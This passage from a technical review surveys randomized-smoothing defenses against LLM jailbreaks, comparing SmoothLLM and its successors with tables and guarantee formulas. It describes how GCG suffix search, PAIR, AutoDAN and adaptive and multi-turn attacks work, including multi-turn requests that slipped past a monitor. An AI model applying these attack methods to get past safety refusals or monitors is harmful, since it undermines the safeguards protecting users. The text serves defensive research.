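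The two versions raised the average certified radius by more than 50%, while clean accuracy was at most about 2% lower than with CERT-ED and RanMASK. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of strings covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only about five extra edits, because each additional edit in the CERT-ED results multiplied the number of covered strings by roughly a million or more.

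### How the methods compare

The methods differ in what they count as an edit as well as in accuracy and cost. The table uses AG-News because both LipsLev and CERT-ED were tested on it:

| Method | Edits covered | Classifiers covered | Certainty | Clean accuracy | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every variant | One character edit | Any | Certain | Unchanged | Up to 85,686 |
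| Intervals, adapted version | One character edit | Convolutional | Certain | 74.8% | Up to 85,686, through the first layers |
| LipsLev | Any number of character edits | Convolutional | Certain | 74.8% | 1 |
| CERT-ED, 90% deleted | Any number of word edits | Any | 95% | 91.7% | 5,000 |

CERT-ED does better than LipsLev even against single-character edits. A character edit changes at most two words, so a radius of 3 words always covers one character edit. At least half of the AG-News items have such a radius. Even if that half included every item CERT-ED mislabels, about 42% of all items would be both correctly labeled and safe from any single-character edit. The figure for LipsLev is 38.8%, and its clean accuracy is much lower.

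LipsLev's advantages are certainty and speed. On a data-center graphics processor, CERT-ED took 2.4 seconds to certify a short news item and 5.8 seconds to certify a longer article. A service can skip the 4,000 extra copies for texts that don't need a certificate, but it still has to classify many copies to get a prediction, and the vote becomes less reliable with fewer than 1,000.

None of these guarantees covers an attacker who edits every word, as in the experiments of Jones and colleagues. They suit long texts in which an attacker has some reason to make only a few changes, such as a news article that must still look professional, whereas a spammer has less reason to limit the changes to six words.

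### Applying certificates to language models

Random deletion is the easiest of these methods to apply to a large language model, because it needs only the model's answers, not its weights. A company could use a language model to label many shortened copies of a text and count how often each label appears. But each certificate would take 5,000 requests, and the model might need further training to label the shortened copies accurately. CERT-ED's good results come from a much smaller model that had this training.

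The method also requires a fixed set of labels to vote on. It can certify that a model will still classify an email as spam, but votes on summaries can't be tallied in the same way, because two good summaries of the same email rarely match word for word. Some jailbreak defenses use two labels, voting on whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request or answers it, but their guarantees depend on an extra assumption about how random changes affect adversarial suffixes.

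## Perturbing prompts at random to stop jailbreaks

Defenders can counter some jailbreaks by adding random typos to the prompt. A machine-optimized adversarial suffix often stops working when a few of its characters change, while an ordinary request usually still makes sense. Wojcik (2023), in *AI Can Write a Wedding Toast or Summarize a Paper*, quotes researcher Alexander Robey, who points out that people can still understand a 200-character prompt after ten of its characters are changed.

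*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to defend against jailbreaks. It changes random characters in several copies of each prompt, rather than splitting tokens at random, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers.

### Why optimized suffixes are fragile

The best-known program for finding suffixes is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), published in 2023. It looks for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement. At each step it uses the model's gradients to pick promising token replacements, tests 512 candidates and keeps the best. With the usual 500 steps, finding one suffix takes about 256,000 model runs, or roughly 90 minutes on a data-center graphics processor.

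Nothing in this search rewards a suffix for surviving typos, and a typo changes the exact tokens that the suffix depends on.

Robey and colleagues tested this on two open chatbots, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. Unaltered suffixes succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. Changing between 5% and 20% of the suffix's characters cut the success rate by at least half at nearly every level tested. According to the paper's text, changing 10% brought the rate below 1% for two of the three kinds of edit, insertions and patches. The caption of the matching figure instead gives this result for substitutions.

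### How SmoothLLM works

The defense has five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, for example ten.
2. Change q percent of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Get the model's answer to each copy.
4. Judge whether each answer is jailbroken.
5. If more than half are jailbroken, return one of those at random. Otherwise return one of the others at random.

Robey and colleagues use three kinds of edit, and draw the new characters from an alphabet of 100 letters, digits, punctuation marks and spaces. Here is each kind at q = 10%, which means two characters in this 20-character question:

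| Edit | "Why is the sky blue?" becomes |
|---|---|
| Insertion: add a random character after each chosen one | Why isR the sky blu7e? |
| Substitution: replace the chosen characters | Why i% the sky bRue? |
| Patch: replace a run of neighbouring characters | Why is the skyX4lue? |

They call the second kind a "swap", but it doesn't exchange neighbouring letters.

The developers explain the other design choices on the research blog DebugML. The edits fall anywhere in the prompt because the defender doesn't know whether it contains a suffix or where the suffix starts. The defense uses more than one copy because the edits in a single copy may miss the important part of the suffix or garble an innocent question.

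In step 5, the system can return an answer that it has just judged to be jailbroken. This makes sense with the simplest judge, which only looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every answer without them as jailbroken, including a correct explanation of why the sky is blue. With this judge, the vote decides whether the system refuses or answers. If a provider had a judge that reliably recognized harmful answers, it could block them without a vote.

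SmoothLLM needs no retraining and no access to the model's weights, so it works for models that a company offers only through an API. The model has to answer N perturbed copies of each prompt, but a server can generate the answers in parallel. On Vicuna, ten copies took 4.2 seconds per prompt and two copies took 3.5 seconds. Perturbing the prompts also lowers the quality of answers to ordinary prompts.

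### Results against optimized suffixes

Robey and colleagues ran GCG on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. They attacked Vicuna and Llama 2 directly and tried the suffixes found for Vicuna on five commercial models. Without a defense, those suffixes succeeded on 28.7% of requests to GPT-3.5, 24.9% to PaLM 2, 5.6% to GPT-4, 1.6% to Claude 2 and 1.3% to Claude 1. SmoothLLM brought the rate below 1% on all seven models.

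These figures are for the best of 30 combinations of N and q for each model, which favours the defense. The choice probably matters little for GCG, since the success rate was also below 1% on both open models with substitutions and more than six copies.

Even two copies helped a great deal. At q = 10%, GCG's success rates were:

| Model | No defense | Insertions | Substitutions | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
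| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

With N = 2, both copies have to produce a jailbroken answer for the attack to succeed, because a tie counts as a refusal.

These results are hard to reconcile with the fragility test. If both copies jailbroke Vicuna on 19% of requests after insertions, a single copy must have done so at least as often. Yet the rate was supposedly below 1% when insertions damaged only the suffix. The rates may differ because SmoothLLM also damages the request, which can confuse the model. Robey and colleagues found that at q = 20% the model often replied that the question made no sense. The keyword judge counted these replies as jailbreaks, so with few copies, more noise sometimes appeared to make the defense worse.

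### Fluent prompts and later tests

Some jailbreaks use ordinary English rather than gibberish. PAIR, introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), has one language model write a persuasive prompt, read the target model's reply and revise the prompt. The attack depends on the prompt's meaning, which typos mostly preserve.

Robey and colleagues compared SmoothLLM with two simpler defenses on a second set of harmful requests, using ten copies and q = 5%. One deletes every word that isn't in a dictionary. The other, a perplexity filter, rejects prompts that a language model finds improbable. The table gives attack success rates:

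| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Deleting unknown words | 10% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Deleting unknown words | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
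| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

Against GCG, a perplexity filter works as well as SmoothLLM and doesn't need ten answers. SmoothLLM works better than the filter against PAIR, although PAIR still succeeded on nearly half of the requests to Vicuna. The settings matter more against PAIR than against GCG. The paper's main results show a 29-fold reduction in PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 with the best N and q, while the fixed settings in the table reduce it about sixfold.

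The original paper also reports near-zero success for an attack based on random search, which combines a written prompt with a suffix that a program improves by trial and error. *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports much higher rates for some models. Prompts made for the undefended models still succeeded against SmoothLLM on 68% of requests to Vicuna and 56% to GPT-4, but on only 4% to GPT-3.5 and none to Llama 2. This may be because the written prompt can still work after SmoothLLM's random changes break the suffix.

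Robey (2024) reports in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that, on the same benchmark, GCG's success rate under SmoothLLM was 4% on Vicuna and GPT-4 and zero on the other two models.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, tested SmoothLLM again while developing a successor. They included Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model than the others:

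| Model | GCG, no defense → SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defense → SmoothLLM | PAIR aimed at SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95.2% → 8.6% | 98% → 52% | 60% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.4% → 0.8% | 12% → 6% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% → 12.0% | 32% → 24% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | 56% → 34% | 40% |

The Llama 2 result matches the original, but SmoothLLM stopped fewer than half of the successful GCG attacks on Qwen2.5, so suffixes may be less fragile on some models than on others. In the abstract of the journal version, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) no longer called SmoothLLM the state of the art and claimed "improved robustness" instead.

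### Attacks designed for SmoothLLM

An adaptive attacker would look for a suffix that survives random edits. GCG can't search for one directly because it needs gradients, and SmoothLLM's random edits and vote aren't differentiable.

Robey and colleagues first considered optimizing the suffix for its average effect over many damaged copies. This failed because a typo can change the number of tokens in a word, so the damaged copies have different lengths and the program can't add up their gradients position by position.

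They then built a stand-in for SmoothLLM that replaces random tokens instead of random characters, which keeps every copy the same length. They used GCG to search for suffixes that worked on average over these copies, then tested the results on the real SmoothLLM with N = 10. The new suffixes did no better than ordinary ones.

This is weak evidence that no such attack exists. A suffix that still works when tokens are replaced with others may fail when they are broken into unfamiliar pieces. The result could mean that robust suffixes are rare or that the stand-in was a poor way to find them.

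Attacks that need only the model's replies avoid the gradient problem. The last column of the table above shows the results when Lin and colleagues let PAIR revise its prompts using replies from the defended system. PAIR's success rate rose by two to eight points but was still lower than without a defense.

### The guarantee for fragile suffixes

Robey and colleagues also calculated how likely SmoothLLM is to stop an attack. They assumed that the attack's suffix is fragile in a specific way, whereas the proofs for classifiers based on random deletion cover any attack within a certain number of edits.

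A suffix is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters differ from the original, and succeeds whenever fewer do. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which the suffix makes up s, and SmoothLLM substitutes M of them. Let α be the probability that one damaged copy defeats the attack. Then

α = Σ h(i) × β(i), for i from k to the smaller of M and s

h(i) = C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

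where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The first factor, h(i), is the probability that exactly i of the M substitutions land in the suffix. The second, β(i), is the probability that at least k of those i characters really change. It is slightly below 1 because a random replacement matches the old character one time in a hundred. The paper prints C(M, i) in place of C(s, i), which would make α almost zero in realistic cases.

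The defense succeeds if at least half of the N copies defeat the attack. The copies are independent, so this is like tossing a biased coin N times:

defense success = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With N = 5, at least three copies must defeat the attack for the vote to succeed. If α is 0.7, the probabilities that exactly three, four and five copies do so are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. These add up to 0.84, so the vote is more reliable than a single copy. If α is 0.3, the same sum is only 0.16, so the vote is less reliable than a single copy. Adding more copies moves the vote's success rate closer to 1 when α is above one half and closer to 0 when it is below.

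The share of characters that SmoothLLM changes can therefore make an enormous difference. The prompts that GCG produced for Llama 2 averaged about 168 characters, with 96 in the suffix. For a prompt of this size and ten copies, the formulas give:

| Changes needed to break the suffix | Characters substituted | α | Defense success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 (q = 5%) | 51% | 66% |
| 5 | 16 (q = 10%) | 99% | over 99.9% |
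| 8 | 8 (q = 5%) | 1% | almost 0% |
| 8 | 16 (q = 10%) | 79% | 99% |

In the third row, all eight substitutions have to land in the suffix, which rarely happens.

Lin and colleagues derive a simpler condition that applies to any kind of random change. The defense succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, this condition requires α to be at least 0.89. The exact sum shows that 0.70 is enough, so the condition is safe but stricter than necessary. It also doesn't tell us how large α is for a real attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) notes that α in the original formula falls towards zero when a jailbreak has no fragile suffix.

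### A probabilistic certificate

Strict k-instability is almost impossible to satisfy. It requires every string that differs from the suffix in at least k places to fail, so one other working suffix of the same length that differs that much would violate it. GCG might well find two working suffixes for the same request, and they would probably differ in most of their characters. The definition also treats all characters alike, although changing one may break the attack while changing another has no effect.

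Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, replaced this assumption with one about random changes. They call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if a damaged copy with at least k changed suffix characters still jailbreaks the model with a probability of at most ε. Another working suffix no longer matters, because random edits would practically never produce it. The new lower limit for α is

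α ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ h(i), for i from k to the smaller of M and s

with the same h(i) as before. The voting formula stays the same. This version leaves out the small chance that a replacement matches the old character, which barely affects the result.

#### Measuring how fast attacks fail

To choose k and ε, they took 500 harmful requests, generated GCG and PAIR attacks on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, and changed more and more characters. The success rate fell gradually and levelled off above zero, roughly following

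success rate after i changes = a × e⁻ᵇⁱ + c

This shape would arise if each change had the same independent chance of hitting a critical character. A larger b means that the attack fails faster, and c is the success rate that remains however many characters change. For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted values were:

| Edit | a | b | c | Success rate after 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 0.292 | 0.376 | 0.013 | 2.0% |
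| Patches | 0.165 | 0.112 | 0.043 | 9.7% |

On this model, each substitution has about a 31% chance of breaking an attack that can be broken, and each character in a patch has about an 11% chance. Scattered edits probably work better because they reach more parts of the suffix. The curves are unreliable for very few changes. With no changes, they give success rates of 31% and 21%, even though the suffixes are identical.

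#### From the curve to a guarantee

Kumarappan and Mehrotra work through an example in which a company wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The substitution curve falls below 5% at six changes, so k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM substitutes 24.

The probability that at least six substitutions land in the suffix is 97.8%, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.93. One copy falls just short of the target. Two copies reach 99.5%, because the defense fails only if both copies do. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten, which gives more than 99.99% by the same formula.

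Patches can't provide this guarantee because their curve doesn't fall below 5% until 28 characters have changed, and a patch in this example covers only 24. The company would have to accept a higher ε or change more of the prompt.

The figure of 99.99% is too optimistic for a different reason. The curve averages over many suffixes, but the voting formula requires the value of α for a single suffix. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every edit and the rest always fail. The average α is then 95%, and the formula gives the defense a near-100% success rate with ten copies. But the attack would still succeed on 5% of requests, no matter how many copies vote. Such suffixes may account for part of the remaining success rate c.

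The fitted values also apply to only one combination of model, attack and edit. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher than GCG's, so a guarantee against PAIR needs a larger k or ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. A suffix optimized to survive typos would have its own curve, and a guarantee based on ordinary GCG suffixes would not cover it.

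## Where random prompt perturbation fails and how it has been repaired

SmoothLLM garbles harmless prompts too, which gives ordinary users worse answers, and it requires more computation. The defense is also much weaker against jailbreaks written in fluent English. Later defenses keep the random copies and the vote but rewrite or repair the text before the model answers it.

### What the defense costs ordinary users

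Answering the copies in parallel limits the delay but not the computation. In tests on JailbreakBench, *SecurityLingua* (2025) found that SmoothLLM used 4,260 extra tokens per request, roughly 15 times the average prompt length. SmoothLLM also rejected about 4% of queries, compared with 8% for a perplexity filter.

Answers get worse as the defense changes more of the prompt. Robey and colleagues measured this on two multiple-choice tests, using ten copies. PIQA asks which of two ways to do an everyday physical task would work, and OpenBookQA asks school science questions with four options:

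| Test and model | No defense | 2% substituted | 2% patch | 5% substituted | 5% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, Llama 2 | 76.7% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| PIQA, Vicuna | 77.4% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 2 | 33.8% | 31.4% | 33.5% | 23.2% | 26.8% |
| OpenBookQA, Vicuna | 33.1% | 30.2% | 31.4% | 23.2% | 25.4% |

At 5% noise, both models did about as well on OpenBookQA as guessing would (25%), although Robey and colleagues describe the scores with and without the defense as particularly close. On PIQA, Llama 2 lost more than half of its lead over guessing (50%) when 5% of characters were substituted. Patches did less harm, probably because they damage fewer words, but they defend less well against GCG suffixes.

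The losses are larger when the model has to follow detailed instructions. The InstructionFollow benchmark checks whether a reply meets explicit requirements, such as using only lowercase letters. Robey and colleagues found that accuracy on it fell roughly in a straight line as the noise rate rose. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, measured these accuracies:

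| SmoothLLM's edits | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defense) | 46.8% | 44.7% | 60.8% |
| Patches | 29.2% | 25.8% | 43.3% |
| Insertions | 23.6% | 23.1% | 44.7% |
| Substitutions | 18.7% | 14.3% | 38.3% |

A defense can avoid this loss by using the damaged copies only to decide whether to refuse, and otherwise answering the original prompt. Robey and colleagues report that such a variant matched the undefended model on InstructionFollow at every noise rate and stopped about as many attacks as SmoothLLM.

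However, the rule printed in the paper can't produce these results. Under that rule, the system answers the original prompt whenever the model refuses at least one copy, which would give the attacker the jailbroken answer. The condition is probably printed backwards, and the system is meant to answer the original prompt only if the model answers every copy. A rule that strict could make the system refuse many harmless requests. If the model had an independent 2% chance of wrongly refusing each damaged copy, it would refuse at least one of ten copies about 18% of the time, and the system would then refuse the request.

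### Jailbreaks with no fragile suffix

SmoothLLM's guarantee is useful only if α, the probability that the attack fails on a randomly perturbed copy of the prompt, is high. A fluent jailbreak, such as a role-play or a made-up scenario, has no suffix that stops working when a few characters change, so α can fall to zero.

Suppose such a prompt has 600 characters and would still work with any 100 of them changed. At a noise rate of 10%, SmoothLLM changes only 60, so the attack still works in every copy and α is zero. The vote then gives the same result as the undefended model, and adding copies doesn't help.

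Pratap and colleagues tested this prediction in an audit published in August 2026. They used six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The audit covered six defenses and produced 13,800 records. Of these, 600 were for SmoothLLM, which was run with ten copies of each prompt and 10% of the characters substituted in each copy. An automated judge decided whether each attack succeeded, and three people checked a sample of its decisions.

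| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% |

On average, SmoothLLM gave no protection, as the theory predicts. The seven-point improvement for Granite could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.32).

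#### Did SmoothLLM make Phi-4 less safe?

The attack success rate for Phi-4 rose by 14 points. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the model learned to refuse harmful requests that are spelled normally, so typos weaken its refusals without changing what the request means. If so, more noise should make a borderline model even less safe, but they did not test this.

Some evidence suggests that random perturbation can make a model answer more harmful requests. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 8.0% of harmful requests with SmoothLLM and only 2.5% without it. With SmoothLLM, it also wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests instead of 8%. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues saw a similar effect when they split tokens at random, which made Vicuna answer more of the harmful requests that had no adversarial suffix.

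But the evidence for Phi-4 is weaker than a 14-point rise suggests. The p-value was about 0.03, and a standard correction for testing six models would require a value below about 0.008. The audit also found other large differences that the defenses shouldn't be able to cause. A perplexity filter only blocks prompts and never changes them, so it can't make a model less safe. Yet attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded 5% of the time with the filter and never without it. Erase-and-Check, which runs a safety filter on shortened versions of a prompt, should also only block prompts, but attacks on DeepSeek succeeded 11% of the time with this defense and never without it. Random variation in the models' answers or mistakes by the judge may explain these differences, and could explain part of the rise for Phi-4 too.

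The vote could also raise the jailbreak success rate even without typos. If a prompt jailbreaks a model on 70% of attempts, more than half of ten copies will succeed 85% of the time. Running the vote on ten copies without typos would separate this effect from that of the typos, but the audit did not do this.

#### Limits of the audit

The attackers in the audit used prompts that were already public and did not know which defense was in place. An adaptive attacker could use the same prompts or look for better ones, so the audit may understate how often attacks would succeed. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts even without a defense, so only Phi-4 and Granite could show any benefit from one. The audit also did not test machine-optimized suffixes, so it doesn't contradict SmoothLLM's good results against GCG.

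### Rewriting the prompt instead of adding typos

Semantic Smoothing, the method that Ji and colleagues proposed, replaces the random typos with rewrites that are meant to keep the prompt's meaning:

1. Make several copies of the prompt.
2. Choose a rewrite for each copy. The options are correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, using synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting.
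3. Have the language model carry out each rewrite and then answer the rewritten prompt.
4. Take a vote and return one of the answers, as in SmoothLLM.

The system can choose rewrites at random or with a small neural network that assigns each option a probability based on the prompt. Training rewards the network when jailbreaks are refused and harmless requests are answered correctly. The network learned to choose mostly summarizing and reformatting for jailbreaks, and mostly spelling correction and tense changes for harmless prompts. A summary can drop the fictional story around a harmful request, while correcting the spelling barely changes a well-written prompt.

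This table gives attack success rates and answer quality for Vicuna-13B. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to improve handwritten jailbreaks, and the adaptive attacks searched directly against the defended system:

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
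| SmoothLLM, substitutions | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 46% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Random rewrites | 8% | 44% | 44% | 58% | 68% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Rewrites chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

Using the network to choose the rewrites almost removed the loss in answer quality and stopped more of the fluent attacks than SmoothLLM did. The network was trained on other GCG, PAIR and InstructionFollow prompts, which may have helped it on those tests. But it also did well on AutoDAN and AlpacaEval, which it was not trained on.

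The defense was less effective against adaptive attacks. It blocked 80% of the PAIR prompts made for the undefended model, but it lowered adaptive PAIR's success rate only from 76% to 34%, a reduction of 55%. The tests used 50 harmful requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

The rewrites also showed that GCG suffixes are more meaningful than they look. Vicuna paraphrased 100 prompts with suffixes, and 83 of the paraphrases contained a recognizable trick, such as asking for the answer in a particular format or tone. People who saw one of Vicuna's replies and two paraphrased prompts matched the reply to the correct prompt 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A paraphrase can therefore preserve part of an attack, although paraphrasing alone cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna to 12%.

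In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, Semantic Smoothing gave no protection against public jailbreaks. The average attack success rate was 16.0% with the defense and 13.3% without it. Adding the defense raised the rate from 24% to 32% for Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% for Granite. Pratap and colleagues argue that a faithful rewrite preserves the harmful request and the story around it, so preserving meaning helps the attacker as well as the ordinary user.

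### Hiding words and letting the model refill them

Self-Denoised Smoothing, introduced by Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, hides random words and then repairs the prompt:

1. Make ten copies and replace a share of the words in each with a mask.
2. Ask the language model to fill the gaps so that the text is fluent and keeps its meaning.
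3. Have the same model answer each completed prompt.
4. Take a vote, as in SmoothLLM.

If the system masks most of the words, guessing them could change the meaning, so it deletes the masks instead.

The repair step addresses a problem that attack success rates can hide. A model may fail to comply with a harmful request only because it can't read it, and the same noise would make harmless requests unreadable too. Ji and colleagues therefore counted only replies in which Vicuna-13B recognized the request as harmful and refused it. They counted confused replies separately:

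| Attack and share of text changed | SmoothLLM, refused | SmoothLLM, confused | Self-Denoised, refused | Self-Denoised, confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 5% | 86% | 4% | 92% | 0% |
| GCG, 15% | 74% | 22% | 100% | 0% |
| GCG, 30% | 24% | 76% | 100% | 0% |
| Adaptive PAIR, 5% | 42% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| Adaptive PAIR, 15% | 56% | 4% | 58% | 0% |
| Adaptive PAIR, 30% | 50% | 18% | 68% | 0% |

With 30% noise, both defenses stopped every GCG attack, but SmoothLLM did so mostly by making the prompt unreadable. Both also stopped 68% of adaptive PAIR attacks, counting confused replies as stopped attacks. Filling the gaps therefore made prompts easier to understand but did not stop more attacks at this noise rate.

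The comparison also puts SmoothLLM at a disadvantage despite the equal percentages, because SmoothLLM changes characters while Self-Denoised Smoothing hides words. Changing 30% of characters would damage about 83% of five-letter words. Neither defense was tested against an adaptive GCG attack.

Ji and colleagues measured accuracy on clean text only for classification, using the Alpaca model. With the defense, it rose from 89% to 90% on film reviews and fell from 85% to 84% on news topics. Under DeepWordBug's typos, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 64.5% on the reviews and from 58.5% to 70.0% on the news. These tests masked only 5% of the words, so they don't show how much worse a chatbot's answers would be for its users at the 30% rate. The defense must also repair each copy before the model can answer it, which adds to the delay.

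In the 2026 audit, Self-Denoised Smoothing had the lowest average attack success rate of the defenses tested on single prompts, at 10.7%. The reduction came entirely from Granite, whose rate fell from 56% to 28%, while Phi-4's rose from 24% to 36% (p ≈ 0.06). Pratap and colleagues point out that the model can often reconstruct a role-play prompt from the 70% of the text that remains. When it follows the instruction to write a fluent, faithful completion, it then also restores the attack.

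### Adding noise and then rewriting the prompt

Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in May 2026, combines random noise with the rewrites from Semantic Smoothing:

1. Make random character or word changes in each copy.
2. Rewrite each damaged copy, for example by correcting or summarizing it.
3. Get the model's answers and vote on whether to refuse.
4. If more than half of the copies get an answer, return the answer to the original prompt. Otherwise, return one of the refusals.

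The noise is meant to break up an optimized suffix, and the rewriting is meant to turn what remains into normal text. Lin and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 3 to 10% of the time against character changes and 17 to 26% against word changes. PAIR succeeded less often against word changes (50 to 60%) than against character changes (72 to 78%). The defense therefore mixes both kinds of change.

In the table, a trained network chooses the rewrites for the last two defenses. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies:

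| Model and defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR, adaptive | InstructionFollow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, none | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, Semantic Smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | – | 61.6% |
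| Qwen2.5-7B, SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 28% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Semantic Smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 16% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Disrupt-and-Rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 12% | 58.0% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing is clearly better than SmoothLLM, but most of the improvement comes from choosing suitable rewrites. For Vicuna, Semantic Smoothing with random rewrites let 42% of PAIR attacks through. Choosing the rewrites with a network cut this to 22%, and also adding noise cut it only slightly further, to 20%.

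Part of the gain in quality over SmoothLLM may also come from answering the original prompt when a request passes the vote, since SmoothLLM returns an answer to a damaged copy. Lin and colleagues did not test SmoothLLM with the same rule.

Erase-and-Check stopped more PAIR attacks, leaving them a success rate of 6% on Vicuna and 12% when the attack was adaptive. But it lowered InstructionFollow accuracy to 19.3%, about half the undefended score.

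On Llama 2, Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for the undefended model. With two copies, it took 1.6 seconds and still kept GCG's success rate at or below 1%.

#### Testing the claim of a tight bound

Lin and colleagues call their lower bound on α "tight", but it is stricter than the exact voting formula, especially with few copies. With ten copies, a prompt that just met the bound for 95% success would actually be stopped about 99.97% of the time. The table compares the two requirements for 95% success, counting a tie as a refusal:

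| Copies | α required by the bound | α actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.37 (impossible) | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.05 (impossible) | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The bound gives no 95% guarantee for five or fewer copies, because that would require a probability above 1. The two-copy version that Lin and colleagues suggest for faster service therefore has no such guarantee, although it worked well in their GCG test.

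They also derive a minimum noise rate by assuming that α rises by at least L for each unit of noise. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change. The derivation needs a lower limit on how fast α rises, and a fluent jailbreak may not have one above zero.

The measured success rates show how often the condition on α fails. If every PAIR prompt for Vicuna had an α of at least 0.70, at most about 5% should succeed against ten copies. The actual rate was 20%, so at least about 16% of the prompts probably had an α below 0.70. For AutoDAN-Turbo, the same calculation gives about 35%.

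### What the defenses add to newer models

The case for adding random typos is weaker if the undefended model already resists optimized suffixes. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GCG succeeded far less often on Qwen2.5 than on the older Vicuna. Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing still lowered GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5, so the defense may help a model that is still somewhat vulnerable. But Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and none of these studies compares GCG's success on a 2026 model with and without a smoothing defense.

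The audit includes 2026 models, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, but tests them only on fluent prompts. Both refused all 100 prompts without a defense, so the defenses could only add overhead. For someone choosing a model to run locally, the model mattered more than the defense. Even with the best defense for Granite, 28% of attacks succeeded, while none succeeded against OLMo 3.1 without a defense.

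Refusing these prompts doesn't make a model safe against other attacks. When Pratap and colleagues spread harmful requests over four turns of conversation, 21% of attacks succeeded on Gemma 4, 35% on Qwen 3.6 and 76% on DeepSeek-R1. A separate program monitored the conversations but missed 88% of the successful attacks across all six models. The audit did not include tests of SmoothLLM or the repaired versions on these conversations, and changing the characters in one message would not remove a request spread over several.
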